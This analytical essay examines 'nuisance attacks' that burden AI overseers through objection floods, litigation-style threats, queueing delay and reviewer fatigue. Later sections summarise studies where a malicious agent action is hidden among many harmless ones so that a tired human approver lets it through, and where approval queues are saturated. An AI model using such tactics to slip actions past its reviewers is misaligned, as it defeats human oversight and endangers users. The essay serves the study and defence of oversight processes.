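# Nuisance attacks that force costly defense of AI oversight

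## What is a nuisance attack on AI oversight?

AI oversight is the work of checking AI systems and the companies that build them. A nuisance attack on AI oversight is a challenge (an objection, complaint, lawsuit, trade or argument) that benefits its author because answering it burdens somebody else, even when it fails on the merits. The idea comes from the economics of litigation, where a nuisance suit is one that a defendant pays to settle even though the plaintiff's case is so weak that the plaintiff would probably never take it to trial.

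Suppose an outside auditor finds that a developer's model fails several safety tests. The contract lets the developer object and requires the auditor to answer each objection in writing before publishing. The developer's lawyers use a language model to draft forty objections in about a week. They dispute things like the sampling, the wording of a definition, and one tester's qualifications. All forty fail, but the developer still benefits. Replying takes the auditor's small team most of a quarter, for a fixed fee, and the product stays on sale all that time with no published audit. The next year, the auditor may soften borderline findings or turn the job down.

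A similar case occurred in drug regulation. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in February 2017, the drug company ViroPharma made at least forty-three submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and brought three federal lawsuits to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. The company's own consultant had warned in 2005 that it could not persuade the agency without clinical data. The FDA had to review and answer every petition, including supplements and amendments, and it generally did so before or at the same time as it approved a generic. In April 2012 it rejected ViroPharma's petition as "unsupported" and approved three generics on the same day. US sales of Vancocin had grown from about $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million in 2011.

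A district court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2019, because the FTC had sued five years after the petitioning stopped and had alleged no current or imminent violation (Tyler, 2020, *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*). Neither court decided whether the petitions were a sham, so the FTC's claims about them remain allegations.

### Who has to answer, and why

What compels overseers to respond varies a good deal across AI oversight mechanisms. For audits, it is often law or contract. *Auditing of AI* (2024) gives two examples of legally required audits: the EU's AI Act calls for conformity assessments of high-risk systems before deployment, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. An auditor whose findings carry legal weight has to be able to defend them. Regulators that run complaint procedures may have a formal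 duty to respond, as the FDA did.

Outsiders use flaw-reporting channels to tell a developer about defects. The developer's staff read these reports more out of need than duty, since any report they skip might describe a real vulnerability. Oversight markets, whose prices guide or trigger decisions such as which system to audit next, also need a response, because a misleading trade distorts the price until somebody puts up money against it. In AI-run review, where AI systems check or argue against each other in front of a judge, an argument that nobody rebuts may win.

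AI oversight also includes the people who approve or reject what AI agents do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. A reviewer who ignores a request either blocks useful work or lets an action through unchecked.

The defender is whoever must answer the attack. In a nuisance attack on AI oversight, this is usually the overseer, although people tend to picture the AI company as the party defending itself.

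### Three conditions

A nuisance attack needs three things. Making the challenge is cheap, ignoring it is costly, and answering it costs more than making it.

Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, argued that ordinary civil courts meet all three conditions. Anyone can file a claim cheaply, and courts can turn away only the plainly frivolous ones. A defendant who does not respond will usually lose without further inquiry. Responding requires evidence that the defendant was not responsible or that no harm occurred, which often costs more to gather than the claim cost to make. They cautioned against reading the model too literally, since it is enough that the challenger will probably win unless the other side spends more.

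That looser version is the one that applies to oversight, where formal default judgments are rare. An unanswered objection leaves the audit report in draft, and an unanswered complaint may expose the regulator to a lawsuit for failing to act. Without a penalty for not responding, the attack would mostly disappear, because an auditor who could ignore weak objections would lose only a few minutes on each.

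The last condition compares the two sides' costs using the cost ratio, which is the amount the attacker must spend for each unit the defender must spend. When the ratio is below 1, attacking costs less than defending. The ratio matters a lot to an attacker who wants to wear the defender down, but less to one who stands to gain a lot in another way. ViroPharma paid for lawyers, a consultant and three federal lawsuits, and it may well have outspent the FDA, but that would still have been worthwhile to protect almost $300 million of annual sales. So although a typical nuisance attack has a cost ratio below 1, a rich challenger who profits from delay doesn't need one, and a remedy that only rebalances the two sides' costs will do less to stop such a challenger.

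Honest challenges can also meet all three conditions. Many complaints take little effort to make and a lot to answer, but their authors only want an answer. A challenge is an attack when its author gains from the burden on the defender rather than from the chance of being right.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a user is convinced that a chatbot treated him unfairly because of his nationality, and he complains to a regulator with no evidence beyond one conversation. The regulator investigates for days and finds nothing. This takes as much work as responding to an attack, but the complaint is a weak claim, not an attack, because the user gains nothing from taking up the regulator's time and would be happy if the inquiry had taken less of it.

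Weakness is hard to define, as Robert Bone showed in *Modeling Frivolous Suits* (1997) by testing definitions on invented lawsuits. A plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning $500,000 who must spend $350,000 on the trial can expect to lose $50,000, yet hardly anyone would call the suit frivolous. Another plaintiff privately thinks there is a 5% chance that the defendant did anything wrong, but expects to win 80% of the time because local juries are careless. Bone calls that suit frivolous, though it is not a nuisance attack on the economic definition because the profit comes from the jury's mistakes. He settled on two kinds of frivolous suit: one in which the plaintiff knows facts that all but rule out liability, and one in which the plaintiff would have found such facts through a reasonable investigation but did not do one.

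Someone who submits a machine-written flaw report without testing it is like a plaintiff who sues without checking whether the claim has merit. The sender leaves the recipient to do the checking, but may mean no harm. The sender hopes for a reward or credit, which would come only if the flaw turned out to be real. That motive puts the case just outside the definition of a nuisance attack, though recipients still have good reason to want fewer such reports.

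By contrast, a challenger's malice matters little in deciding whether a challenge is a nuisance. Suppose a rival who wants to spoil a product launch correctly reports that the product leaks medical records. The report is valid whatever the rival's motives, and the overseer should be glad to have it. Motive matters only when it shapes the form of the challenge. If the rival splits the finding into thirty reports, each with its own deadline, the finding is still sound, but the twenty-nine extra replies are a nuisance.

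A flood of valid reports can do as much damage as an attack, even when no one intends harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Past that point, some submissions go unread or all of them are read less carefully. This limit applies regardless of the submitters' intent or the quality of the submissions. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity. "Flooding" is the neutral word for any surge that strains a defender in this way, and many recorded surges seem to have come from people acting in good faith.

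A technical denial-of-service attack, which knocks a server offline by sending it more requests than it can process, easily meets the cost conditions but falls outside the definition because there is no claim to answer. Network engineers can drop the traffic without judging anyone's argument. Ten thousand machine-written complaints sent through a regulator's web form, however, contain claims that people must assess, even if the server never slows down. The scarce resource in that case is human judgment, and a filter that separates people from bots does not help much when real complainants also use bots to write.

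### What the attacker gets

The attacker's classic goal is a settlement, in which the auditor drops a finding because that costs less than defending it. Attrition requires no settlement, since the attacker gains directly from using up the defender's time, money or staff. Delay benefits anyone who profits from the status quo, such as a company whose product stays on sale while the objections are pending. An attack can also deter other researchers. Someone who watches a colleague spend a year answering lawyers may choose a safer topic, which benefits the attacker without further effort or expense.

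### Oversight as a target

Most research on human oversight of AI examines whether it works, but a smaller and newer body of work examines whether someone could attack it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, a group that includes staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that human oversight "creates a new attack surface", meaning a new set of points at which an attacker can do harm. They treat an oversight process as if it were a piece of software, map how data flows through it, and go through a standard list of threats. The assets they want to protect include availability, which means that the oversight process must be working at all times, and the threats include flooding.

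The flooding they describe, though, targets servers and networks. Their diagram also has an arrow directly from users to the oversight staff for feedback and reports, which they call an important oversight signal in many applications. A nuisance attack would use this feedback channel, so their defenses against flooding, which monitor and filter network traffic, would probably miss it.

Other researchers have described the same weakness without considering an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses the term "oversight saturation" for when AI agents produce more activity than human reviewers can handle. Reviewers start to trust the machine's output by default or approve requests by reflex. The report warns that this can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.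 Reviewers may struggle to notice it themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents working on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, sometimes by turning on a mode that allows every action, because the alternative was hundreds of approval prompts per session.

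If reviewers tire, asking them to review more can make oversight less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 decisions and then tires. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan also modeled an adversary who exploits the fatigue, and found that sparing the reviewer routine requests delays the attack's success but does not prevent it. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers, so the percentages mean little outside the model. Still, it is plausible that responding to a flood of requests by reviewing all of them lets more dangerous actions through.

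Adding reviewers gives limited relief. In a theoretical model with uncalibrated numbers, Naito shows that if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity does not otherwise grow, doubling capacity once delays overload by 2.6 years. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when it is exceeded, adding reviewers, pausing low-priority agents or slowing the system down. This is sensible advice for a company supervising its own agents, but in a complaint procedure the challenger may want the slowdown.

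Saturation and nuisance attacks exploit the same shortage, but most studies of saturation don't include anyone who profits from it. The economics of nuisance suits does, though researchers have seldom applied it explicitly to AI oversight. Research on frivolous lawsuits, the security of oversight, markets and AI debate has largely developed separately. Perhaps the closest work is *AI and the law* (2024), which applies Rosenberg and Shavell's model to the effect of generative AI on frivolous litigation. In the model, frivolous suits increase if the cost of filing falls faster than the cost of defending, and decrease if it falls more slowly.

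The same race is happening in oversight, where a language model can draft the forty objections and most of the replies. The savings may not be equal for both sides. Naito argues that when a named person is accountable for the reply, a machine's check does not fulfill the duty to review, because somebody still has to verify the machine's work. The developer's lawyers can file an objection that nobody has read closely, but the auditor cannot safely reply that way.

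## Why would a defender pay to end a claim that both sides know is weak?

A defender would pay mostly because of the order in which the two sides must spend money. In earlier economic models of litigation, a plaintiff could win only by going to trial, so a plaintiff who would never go to trial had no way to threaten the defendant. Rosenberg and Shavell added an earlier step, in which the plaintiff files a claim and the defendant loses automatically unless she pays for a defense.

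Their example uses small, round numbers. Filing costs the plaintiff $25. A defense costs the defendant $200. Going through with a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 and give him a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Both sides know all these figures, judge a gamble by its average payoff, and pay their own costs whoever wins. Play goes as follows:

1. The plaintiff either does nothing or files a claim and demands a sum to settle it.
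2. The defendant pays the sum, ignores the claim, or refuses and pays for a defense.
3. If she defends herself, the plaintiff either drops the case or takes it to trial.

Economists solve a game like this by reasoning backward from the last move. The plaintiff's expected award at trial is 1% of $1,000, or $10, and going to trial costs him $100, so he drops the case once the defendant has put up a defense. The defendant knows this, but defending costs her $200, and ignoring the claim means losing $1,000 by default. If he demands $180 to settle, she pays because that is less than either alternative. She would pay any demand up to $200, and he files because he can foresee that.

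Let f be the cost of filing, b the cost of the defense, a the plaintiff's cost of trial, p his chance of winning, and w the amount at stake. If pw is less than a, the plaintiff would not go to trial. He still files whenever f is less than the smaller of b and w, and he collects that smaller amount. The amount at stake matters because a defender would not pay $200 to escape a $50 claim.

Once the chance of winning, p, is low enough that the plaintiff would not go to trial, lowering it further does not change the settlement. A claim with one chance in ten thousand settles for the same $200 as a claim with one chance in a hundred.

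The same mechanism helps some people with good claims. Rosenberg and Shavell give the example of a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 at a trial that would cost him $250. His expected judgment is $210, so he would not go to trial either. He can still settle for up to $200, instead of getting nothing, because the defendant wants to avoid the cost of a defense. A plaintiff who would go to trial can ask for more, up to the defense cost plus the expected judgment. With $1,000 at stake instead of $300, the same plaintiff could get up to $900.

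The plaintiff can get at most $200. He gets all of it in this model because he makes a single demand that the defendant can only accept or refuse. If they split the savings equally, he would get $100, still four times his filing cost. He may not even need to file, since a believable threat to file is worth $175, the $200 settlement minus the $25 filing cost.

Patent litigation offers some evidence that defendants pay on this basis. The FTC (2016), in *Patent Assertion Entity Activity*, used subpoenas to study 22 firms that buy patents and make money by licensing them or suing. Firms that sued first and licensed afterward filed 96% of the infringement suits in the study but earned only about 20% of the revenue. Their licenses typically brought in less than the low end of the cost of defending the early stages of a suit, which the FTC called "consistent with nuisance litigation".

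Some 77% of these settlements were for less than $300,000, which the FTC treated as the benchmark for a nuisance payment. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations* objects that the benchmark comes from a single survey of litigation costs. A more basic problem is that the size of a payment cannot show why a company made it, since a company that had infringed a patent of little value would also settle cheaply.

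### Why high defense costs are not enough

In *Nuisance Suits*, Rasmusen (1996) calls it a misconception that anyone who can threaten an expensive fight can get paid to call it off. Suppose the defendant in the example above need not spend anything until the trial begins. The plaintiff demands $180 and she refuses. He would now have to pay $100 for an expected $10, so he gives up and loses the $25 he has already spent. He would give up even if her defense cost $200,000, because he would drop the case before she had to spend any of it.

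So Rosenberg and Shavell's result depends on the defendant having to spend before the plaintiff does, and it is unclear how often that happens in court. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who developed the two main alternative theories, thought that in a great many cases the defendant has to spend very little before the plaintiff starts spending too. Rosenberg and Shavell accept that a defendant can cheaply ask a judge to dismiss a claim at the outset, but they argue that a skilled plaintiff can draft a claim that survives this request, after which the defendant has to gather evidence.

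In AI oversight, contracts or procedures often determine which side has to spend first, and the order can be quite bad for the overseer. An auditor with forty objections to answer has to do nearly all of the work before the developer has to do anything more.

A plaintiff can also make a threat of trial believable by paying the lawyers in advance, as Rasmusen describes. Once the plaintiff has spent the $100, going to trial costs him nothing more, so even an expected $10 is worth having. The defendant then faces $210 in defense costs and expected liability. A salaried legal department has a similar effect if its lawyers have no more valuable work to do. In *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, Bebchuk and Klement (2009) include a plaintiff's retainer or contingency-fee arrangement among six reasons that such a suit can extract a settlement. Large AI developers keep lawyers on staff, so an overseer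 should probably not count on a developer to drop a weak objection just because pursuing it looks wasteful.

The plaintiff might also go to trial out of stubbornness or anger. *Litigation with negative expected value suits* (Deck, Pecorino and Solomon, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing plaintiffs dropped losing suits only three-quarters of the time, though in theory they should always drop them. Rasmusen calculates what this uncertainty is worth to a plaintiff by multiplying the chance that he will go to trial by the defendant's total expected cost if he does. With a one-in-four chance and Rosenberg and Shavell's numbers, that comes to a quarter of $210, or $52.50, which is about twice the cost of filing, even if the defendant can wait until trial to spend anything. The $52.50 is only a rough indication, because the one-in-four figure comes from the experiment,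 which used a different game.

### When the defender cannot tell weak claims from strong ones

Bebchuk's first theory, in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (1987, journal version 1988), drops the assumption that both sides know how weak the claim is. The plaintiff knows what a trial is worth to him after costs, but the defendant knows only how that value varies across plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs would lose money at trial and will drop the claim if the defendant offers nothing, while others will go to trial. She has to make one offer without knowing which kind she faces.

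If the defender raises her offer by a dollar, she pays a dollar more to every plaintiff who would have accepted anyway, including all the weak ones. In return, a few more strong plaintiffs settle, and each of those settlements saves her an amount equal to both sides' trial costs. She keeps the plaintiff's savings as well as her own because a borderline plaintiff accepts exactly what the trial is worth to him after his own costs. Her best offer is the one at which the extra cost equals the extra saving.

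To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a trial costs the two sides $300 in total, as in Rosenberg and Shavell's example, and is worth anywhere from $0 to $400 to a strong plaintiff, with every value equally likely.

| Share of plaintiffs who are weak | Best offer | Strong plaintiffs who go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 25% |
| 20% | $200 | 50% |
| 40% | $33 | 92% |
| 43% or more | $0 | 100% |

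When one plaintiff in five is weak, each weak plaintiff collects $200 for a case he would never have taken to trial. The strong plaintiffs pay for much of this, because they get lower offers and twice as many of them end up in court. Bebchuk proves that both effects hold whatever the numbers.

The last row matters most for flooding. If language models multiply weak challenges, an overseer who reasons like Bebchuk's defendant will at some point stop making concessions. That would deny attackers concessions, but every honest challenger would also have to go through the full procedure, even for complaints the overseer would once have resolved with a phone call.

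Bebchuk notes that only the defendant makes offers in the model, though in practice the plaintiff's own demand may reveal something about the strength of his case. Rules that make plaintiffs disclose evidence early would also reduce the difference in what the two sides know, and Bebchuk expects them to make weak suits less profitable and let more strong ones settle.

### Costs that come in stages

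The second theory returns to a claim that both sides know is weak. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, starts from the fact that the two sides spend money on a lawsuit over time and can settle along the way. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, work through his main example before criticizing it. In that example, the plaintiff expects a judgment of $100, and the case would cost each side $140.

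If each side had to spend the $140 all at once, the plaintiff would lose $40 by suing. The defendant would know that and offer nothing. The costs could instead come in two stages of $70, with a round of bargaining before each.

When the two sides bargain before the second stage, each has already spent its first $70. The plaintiff can spend another $70 to get $100, a gain of $30, so he will go on if they don't settle. The defendant would then lose $170, made up of $70 in costs and the $100 judgment. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between $30 and $170 to a trial, and if they split the gains equally, they settle for $100.

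Before the first stage, the plaintiff expects that $100 settlement if he goes ahead. Spending $70 to reach it would leave him $30 better off, so his threat to begin is believable. The defendant would spend $70 and then pay the $100 settlement. The range is again $30 to $170, and they again settle at $100. The plaintiff collects $100 before either stage begins, even though litigating the suit to the end would have lost him $40.

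Bebchuk (1996) argues in *On Divisibility and Credibility* that dividing the costs into more stages may help the plaintiff and can never hurt him. But a very weak claim needs many stages. Rosenberg and Shavell's example, with a 1% chance of winning, is worth $10 at trial and costs the plaintiff $100 to try. He will only go through with the last stage if it costs him less than $10, which takes at least eleven equal stages. Dividing the costs therefore helps a middling claim with high costs more than a hopeless one. In oversight, the stages might be a written objection, a meeting, an internal appeal and then a lawsuit, which is enough to make a doubtful objection worth pressing but probably not an absurd one.

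Schwartz and Wickelgren object to the equal split, which Bebchuk derives by assuming that in each round one side, chosen at random, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Real negotiators can make counteroffers. When the plaintiff asks for $100 before the second stage, the defendant can offer $30 instead. He would net only $30 by continuing, so he has no reason to continue while her offer stands. (If he is indifferent, she can offer $31.) He can make as many counteroffers as he likes, and she can repeat hers each time. She has no reason to pay more, because her only fear was that he would continue.

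If the second settlement is worth only $30, the plaintiff would lose money by spending $70 to reach it. His threat to sue is therefore not credible, and the defendant pays nothing. Adding more stages does not help the plaintiff, because each extra dollar he spends early raises the later settlement by only a dollar.

The argument also works in reverse, for a defendant with a weak defense. In Schwartz and Wickelgren's example, the plaintiff has a claim worth $200, and the defendant has a defense that would halve it but cost each side $140. If she had to spend the $140 all at once, it would exceed the $100 she saved, so the plaintiff could ignore the threat and insist on $200. If the cost is split into two stages of $70, she would finish the defense once she had started, because the last $70 saves her $100. After the first stage, the plaintiff can expect only $100 minus his own last $70, so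 he will settle for $30. Spending her first $70 therefore cuts the settlement from $200 to $30. The plaintiff can see at the start that he would spend $70 to collect $30, so he drops the claim.

This should worry overseers more than it comforts them. An auditor answering a developer's objections is like a defendant and can try replying "30". But a regulator that brings an enforcement case is like a plaintiff, so the developer can reduce the value of a sound case by raising weak defenses that the regulator must pay to answer.

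The "30" reply also depends on the defendant losing nothing when the talks drag on. Schwartz and Wickelgren state that their defendant prefers delay because it postpones payment. In an audit, delay is often the main harm, and a developer that benefits from it can reject every counteroffer and lose nothing. Their objection therefore seriously weakens Bebchuk's theory as an account of ordinary lawsuits between well-informed parties, but weakens it less where waiting hurts the defender.

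Grundfest and Huang (2006) offer a reason to start a losing case that the counteroffer does not remove. A plaintiff who can quit partway through may pay for the first stage to learn whether the rest is worth pursuing. Suppose the $100 expected judgment in Bebchuk's example is really a one-in-three chance of $300, and the first stage, which costs $70, reveals whether he will win it. Two times in three he learns that he won't and stops, and otherwise he spends another $70 to collect $300. After the second-stage cost, he collects about $77 on average, so a suit that looked like a $40 loss is worth about $7. A developer might object to an audit for the same reason, hoping that the auditor's reply will reveal a real mistake. Whether that counts as a nuisance is debatable, since the gain comes from the chance of being right.

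### What a defender can do alone

Two defenses need no change in the rules, and Rosenberg and Shavell describe both. (Rules that change the game, such as making the loser pay or letting a court bar settlement, are another matter.)

A defender can fight a claim that would be cheaper to settle, so that later plaintiffs expect a fight. If a plaintiff demands $180 and defending costs $200, each fight costs $20 more than settling. Each later claim this deters saves $180, so the policy breaks even if nine fights deter one claim.

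The Tax Division of the US Justice Department has a written policy of not settling for nuisance value. *Settlement Reference Manual* (Seidman, DiCicco and Meland, 2012) states that such settlements would encourage suits "no matter how baseless". The division also declines to give up 10% or 15% of a case merely because any trial carries some risk, but it does concede when the government's position is wrong. The lawyers handling the cases have no authority to settle them, which presumably makes the policy easier to keep when a lawyer is tired of a case.

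Chicago tried something similar with lawsuits against its police. In 2009 the city began going to trial over small cases that it would previously have settled to save on legal fees. The share of cases ending in settlement fell from about 67% to 24%, and officials expected half as many new suits, according to CBS News' *City Wins 3 Court Cases Against Police* (2010). Small settlements had cost $9 million a year in 2007 and 2008 and were on course to cost $1.7 million. Outside lawyers, who charged $35,000 a case plus a bonus for winning at trial, added a little more than $5 million a year in costs. The city later put the fall in new suits at 47%, according to the same article.

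These figures come from the city, which was defending its own policy. Larry Jackowiak, a plaintiffs' lawyer, said he had offered to settle one case for $10,000. The city refused and lost at trial. It owed $7,500 to his client, $153,000 in his side's legal fees and $35,000 to its own lawyers, in total almost twenty times the offer. He also said that many of his clients had criminal records and stood no chance with a jury, so "the door has been slammed shut". Some of the suits that disappeared were probably sound.

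The strategy did not solve the problem either. In 2016 the city paid nearly $32 million in 187 misconduct suits and another $20 million to outside lawyers, according to Capitol Fax's *From the Chicago Reporter…* (2017). Those totals include large cases, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures for small ones.

New York made the same pledge in January 2015, after paying $5,000 to a man who had threatened officers with a machete before they shot him. DNAinfo (2015) reported that the payment was for "so-called nuisance value". Federal suits against the police fell from 1,230 in 2014 to 1,111 in 2015, according to Newsweek. But claims against the department also fell over a fiscal year that began about six months before the pledge, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed.

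Attackers can build reputations too. Rasmusen points out that a plaintiff who expects more disputes may accept a loss in one case to make later threats believable. A large developer that deals with many auditors can afford this more easily than an audit firm with three clients can.

The other defense is to share evidence across cases. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a defendant facing 1,000 related nuisance suits. Preparing the facts common to all of them costs $20,000, and each suit needs another $50 of work. That averages $70 a case, so the most any plaintiff can extract falls to that amount. If filing costs the plaintiff more than $70, counting his time and trouble, he will not sue.

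At the $25 filing cost in the main example, the plaintiff would still sue. His best possible profit falls from $175 to $45, which helps the defendant a good deal but doesn't stop the suits. She may be able to settle for less than $70, because once she has spent the $20,000, answering the next suit costs her only $50, and she has no reason to pay more than that to avoid it.

Sharing a defense works only when there are many similar challenges. With 100 suits instead of 1,000, the average cost rises to $250. An auditor could write one careful defense of its sampling method and reuse it for every client that objects to the method. But forty objections on forty different subjects would leave little to reuse, and a language model can generate that variety easily.

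### What settlement means for an overseer

Overseers rarely pay challengers money, but they can make other concessions. An auditor might drop a borderline finding if the developer withdraws its other objections, or agree to leave a contested system out of next year's audit. A regulator might grant an exemption or allow six more months to comply. Each concession saves the overseer the cost of answering, just as the $180 payment saves the defendant $200.

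The comparison fails on who bears the loss. In a lawsuit, the defendant pays the settlement herself, so she never gives up more than the defense would have cost her. When an auditor drops a finding, most of the harm falls on the people who use the product. The auditor weighs the work of answering against only its own loss, perhaps some damage to its reputation, so it may drop a finding worth far more to the public than the work it avoids. min(b, w) still limits what the auditor is willing to lose, but not the losses of others.

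Money is also easier to divide than an audit finding. The "30" reply works because the defendant can offer exactly what continuing is worth to the plaintiff. An auditor that finds a model leaks medical records can make cruder concessions, such as softening the wording or delaying publication by a week, but the developer may value these very differently than the auditor does.

Such deals would also be hard to detect, because a finding that an auditor removes from a draft may leave no public trace, whereas a court settlement usually leaves some record of the case. There seems to be no documented instance of an AI auditor trading away a finding for this reason, but that is weak evidence about whether this happens.

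Some public bodies cannot settle. A regulator may lack the legal power to grant an exemption, or its rules may forbid concessions unrelated to the merits, as the Tax Division's policy does. A challenger who knows this and wants only a concession has no reason to bring a challenge, but one who wants delay still does, because the body must respond even if it cannot settle, as the FDA had to respond to ViroPharma.

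## How can an attacker profit when the defender never settles?

An attacker can profit even when the defender never settles, by using up time the defender would otherwise spend finding violations. An auditor who spends a week answering objections has a week less to read files, and any violations in the files she never reads stay hidden.

This kind of attrition pays when:

*gain from an undetected violation × fall in the chance of detection > total cost of the challenges*

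The attacker's gain includes the profit it keeps from breaking the rule and the fine it escapes. A challenge only has to look serious enough that the defender must answer it, and its chance of success does not appear in the condition.

Economists use the broader term "avoidance" for anything offenders do to make detection less likely. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) calls it half the problem of law enforcement and says that the theory largely ignores it. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that when offenders spend money on avoidance, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. A higher fine makes a violation less attractive, but it also raises the gain from hiding one, which can make more challenges worthwhile.

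### An auditor with 1,000 hours

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has 1,000 hours a quarter and is responsible for 200 files. Checking a file takes 10 hours, so she checks 100 files, chosen at random. One file contains a violation worth $100,000 to the developer if nobody finds it. She would find it if she checked that file, so the chance of detection is 50%.

The developer now files forty meritless challenges. Each costs $50 to make and takes the auditor 10 hours to answer. She spends 400 hours on them, which leaves her time to check only 60 files, so the chance of detection falls by 20 percentage points to 30%. That reduction is worth $20,000 to the developer, which spent $2,000 on the challenges. Its net gain is $18,000, or $450 per challenge, even though the auditor rejected all forty.

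Each challenge displaces one file out of 200, which lowers the chance of detection by half a percentage point. If a violation is worth $100,000 to the developer, that reduction is worth $500, so the developer would pay up to that much per challenge. At $50 per challenge, the attack is profitable for any violation worth more than $10,000. On these numbers, the developer also has no reason to stop at forty challenges, since a hundred would use up all 1,000 hours and bring it a net $45,000.

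The condition does not depend on the auditor's costs. If her time costs $100 an hour, each answer costs $1,000. A developer hiding a $1 million violation would gain $5,000 from each challenge, so it could spend several times as much as she does on each one and still profit.

The example assumes that answering challenges and checking files draw on the same hours. The auditor could set aside 100 hours a quarter for challenges and keep the other 900 for checks. She would then check 90 files, and the developer could gain at most $4,500, which it would get by filing only ten challenges. If it filed forty anyway, she would not answer the last ones until the fourth quarter. Naito proves the general version of this tradeoff. A cap on review time protects reviewers however much work arrives, but if work keeps arriving faster than the cap allows, the backlog grows without limit. Protecting the time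 for checks therefore replaces attrition with delay, which doesn't help against a developer that wanted delay all along.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, describes something similar in US environmental rulemaking. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consider every comment, and it puts almost no pressure on commenters to be brief. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010), she argues that a participant does not have to persuade its opponents, because it "need only wear them down". This can happen even if nobody intends it. As the record grows, groups with less money stop reading it, and the agency loses their help in picking out what matters. Wagner is writing about making rules rather than finding violations, but an auditor who relies on outside researchers could lose their help in the same way.

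### How a few more cases cause long delays

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much delay an attacker can cause. In the standard single-server model, cases arrive at random and a reviewer handles them one at a time, with some taking longer than others. If she can finish μ cases a day on average and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days.

Suppose a reviewer can finish 10 cases a day. With 8 arrivals a day, the average case takes half a day. With 9 it takes one day, and with 9.5 it takes two. An attacker who raises arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day makes the average case take four times as long. At $50 a challenge, the extra 1.5 cases cost the attacker $75 a day. If arrivals reach 10 a day, the average wait grows without limit.

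An attacker profits from delay when the days gained are worth more than the challenges cost. ViroPharma's sales of Vancocin, for example, were almost $300 million a year, or about $800,000 a day. Even after production costs, an extra day and a half of those sales would probably pay for years of challenges at $75 a day.

However, the formula gives long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity can take months to reach its average, so a short burst of challenges would do less harm than these figures suggest. The attack works best on an overseer who is already busy, as many are, because a reviewer with plenty of spare time would barely notice an extra case or two.

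Waiting matters most when somebody has to decide before an action becomes irreversible. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, models agents' requests for human approval as a version of the queue with several reviewers. It counts review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. If a bank can recall a payment within a day, the reviewer in the example will usually decide in time when there are 8 arrivals a day, but usually too late when there are 9.5.

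*SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied when nobody can review it in time. That stops an attacker who hopes to slip a bad action past an overloaded reviewer. But an attacker who wants to block other people's legitimate work could do so by filling the review queue.

### Tired reviewers

The example so far assumes that the auditor reads her remaining files as carefully as before. If challenges also tire her, the attacker gains twice, because the chance of detection is the chance that she checks a file times the chance that she notices the violation in it. Suppose she notices 80% of violations when fresh and 60% when tired. Forty challenges then cut the chance of detection from 40% to 18%. Had she stayed fresh, it would have fallen only to 24%, so her fatigue is worth an extra $6,000 to the developer.

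Turan's simulation, which found that sending every action to a human can be less safe than sending some, relies on a similar assumption. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of decisions. Each further decision lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 decisions is 50% reliable after 50 decisions and reaches the minimum after 65.

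An automated guard scores each action for risk and decides which to send to this reviewer. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64% of actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 10 or 25, and 72% to one with a capacity of 50. These best rates are so high probably partly because Turan had labeled two-thirds of the 125 test actions as needing approval or blocking. With mostly routine work, the best rate would presumably be lower.

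Turan then has an attacker hide one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, but it succeeds about 80% of the time by 250. The attack's highest success rate against the 88% guard is also about 80%.

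These results come from modeling, but there is also some evidence from people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with Claude Code, an AI agent that asks permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

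The decline supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse, but not that they start out perfect. These testers missed about five dangerous commands in six even early on, so an attacker had at most 17 percentage points to gain by tiring them. Anthropic had a reason to publicize poor results for manual review, because it was announcing an automated replacement for these permission requests. The replacement blocked 89% of the same commands however long the session lasted. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the people who clicked fastest all along.

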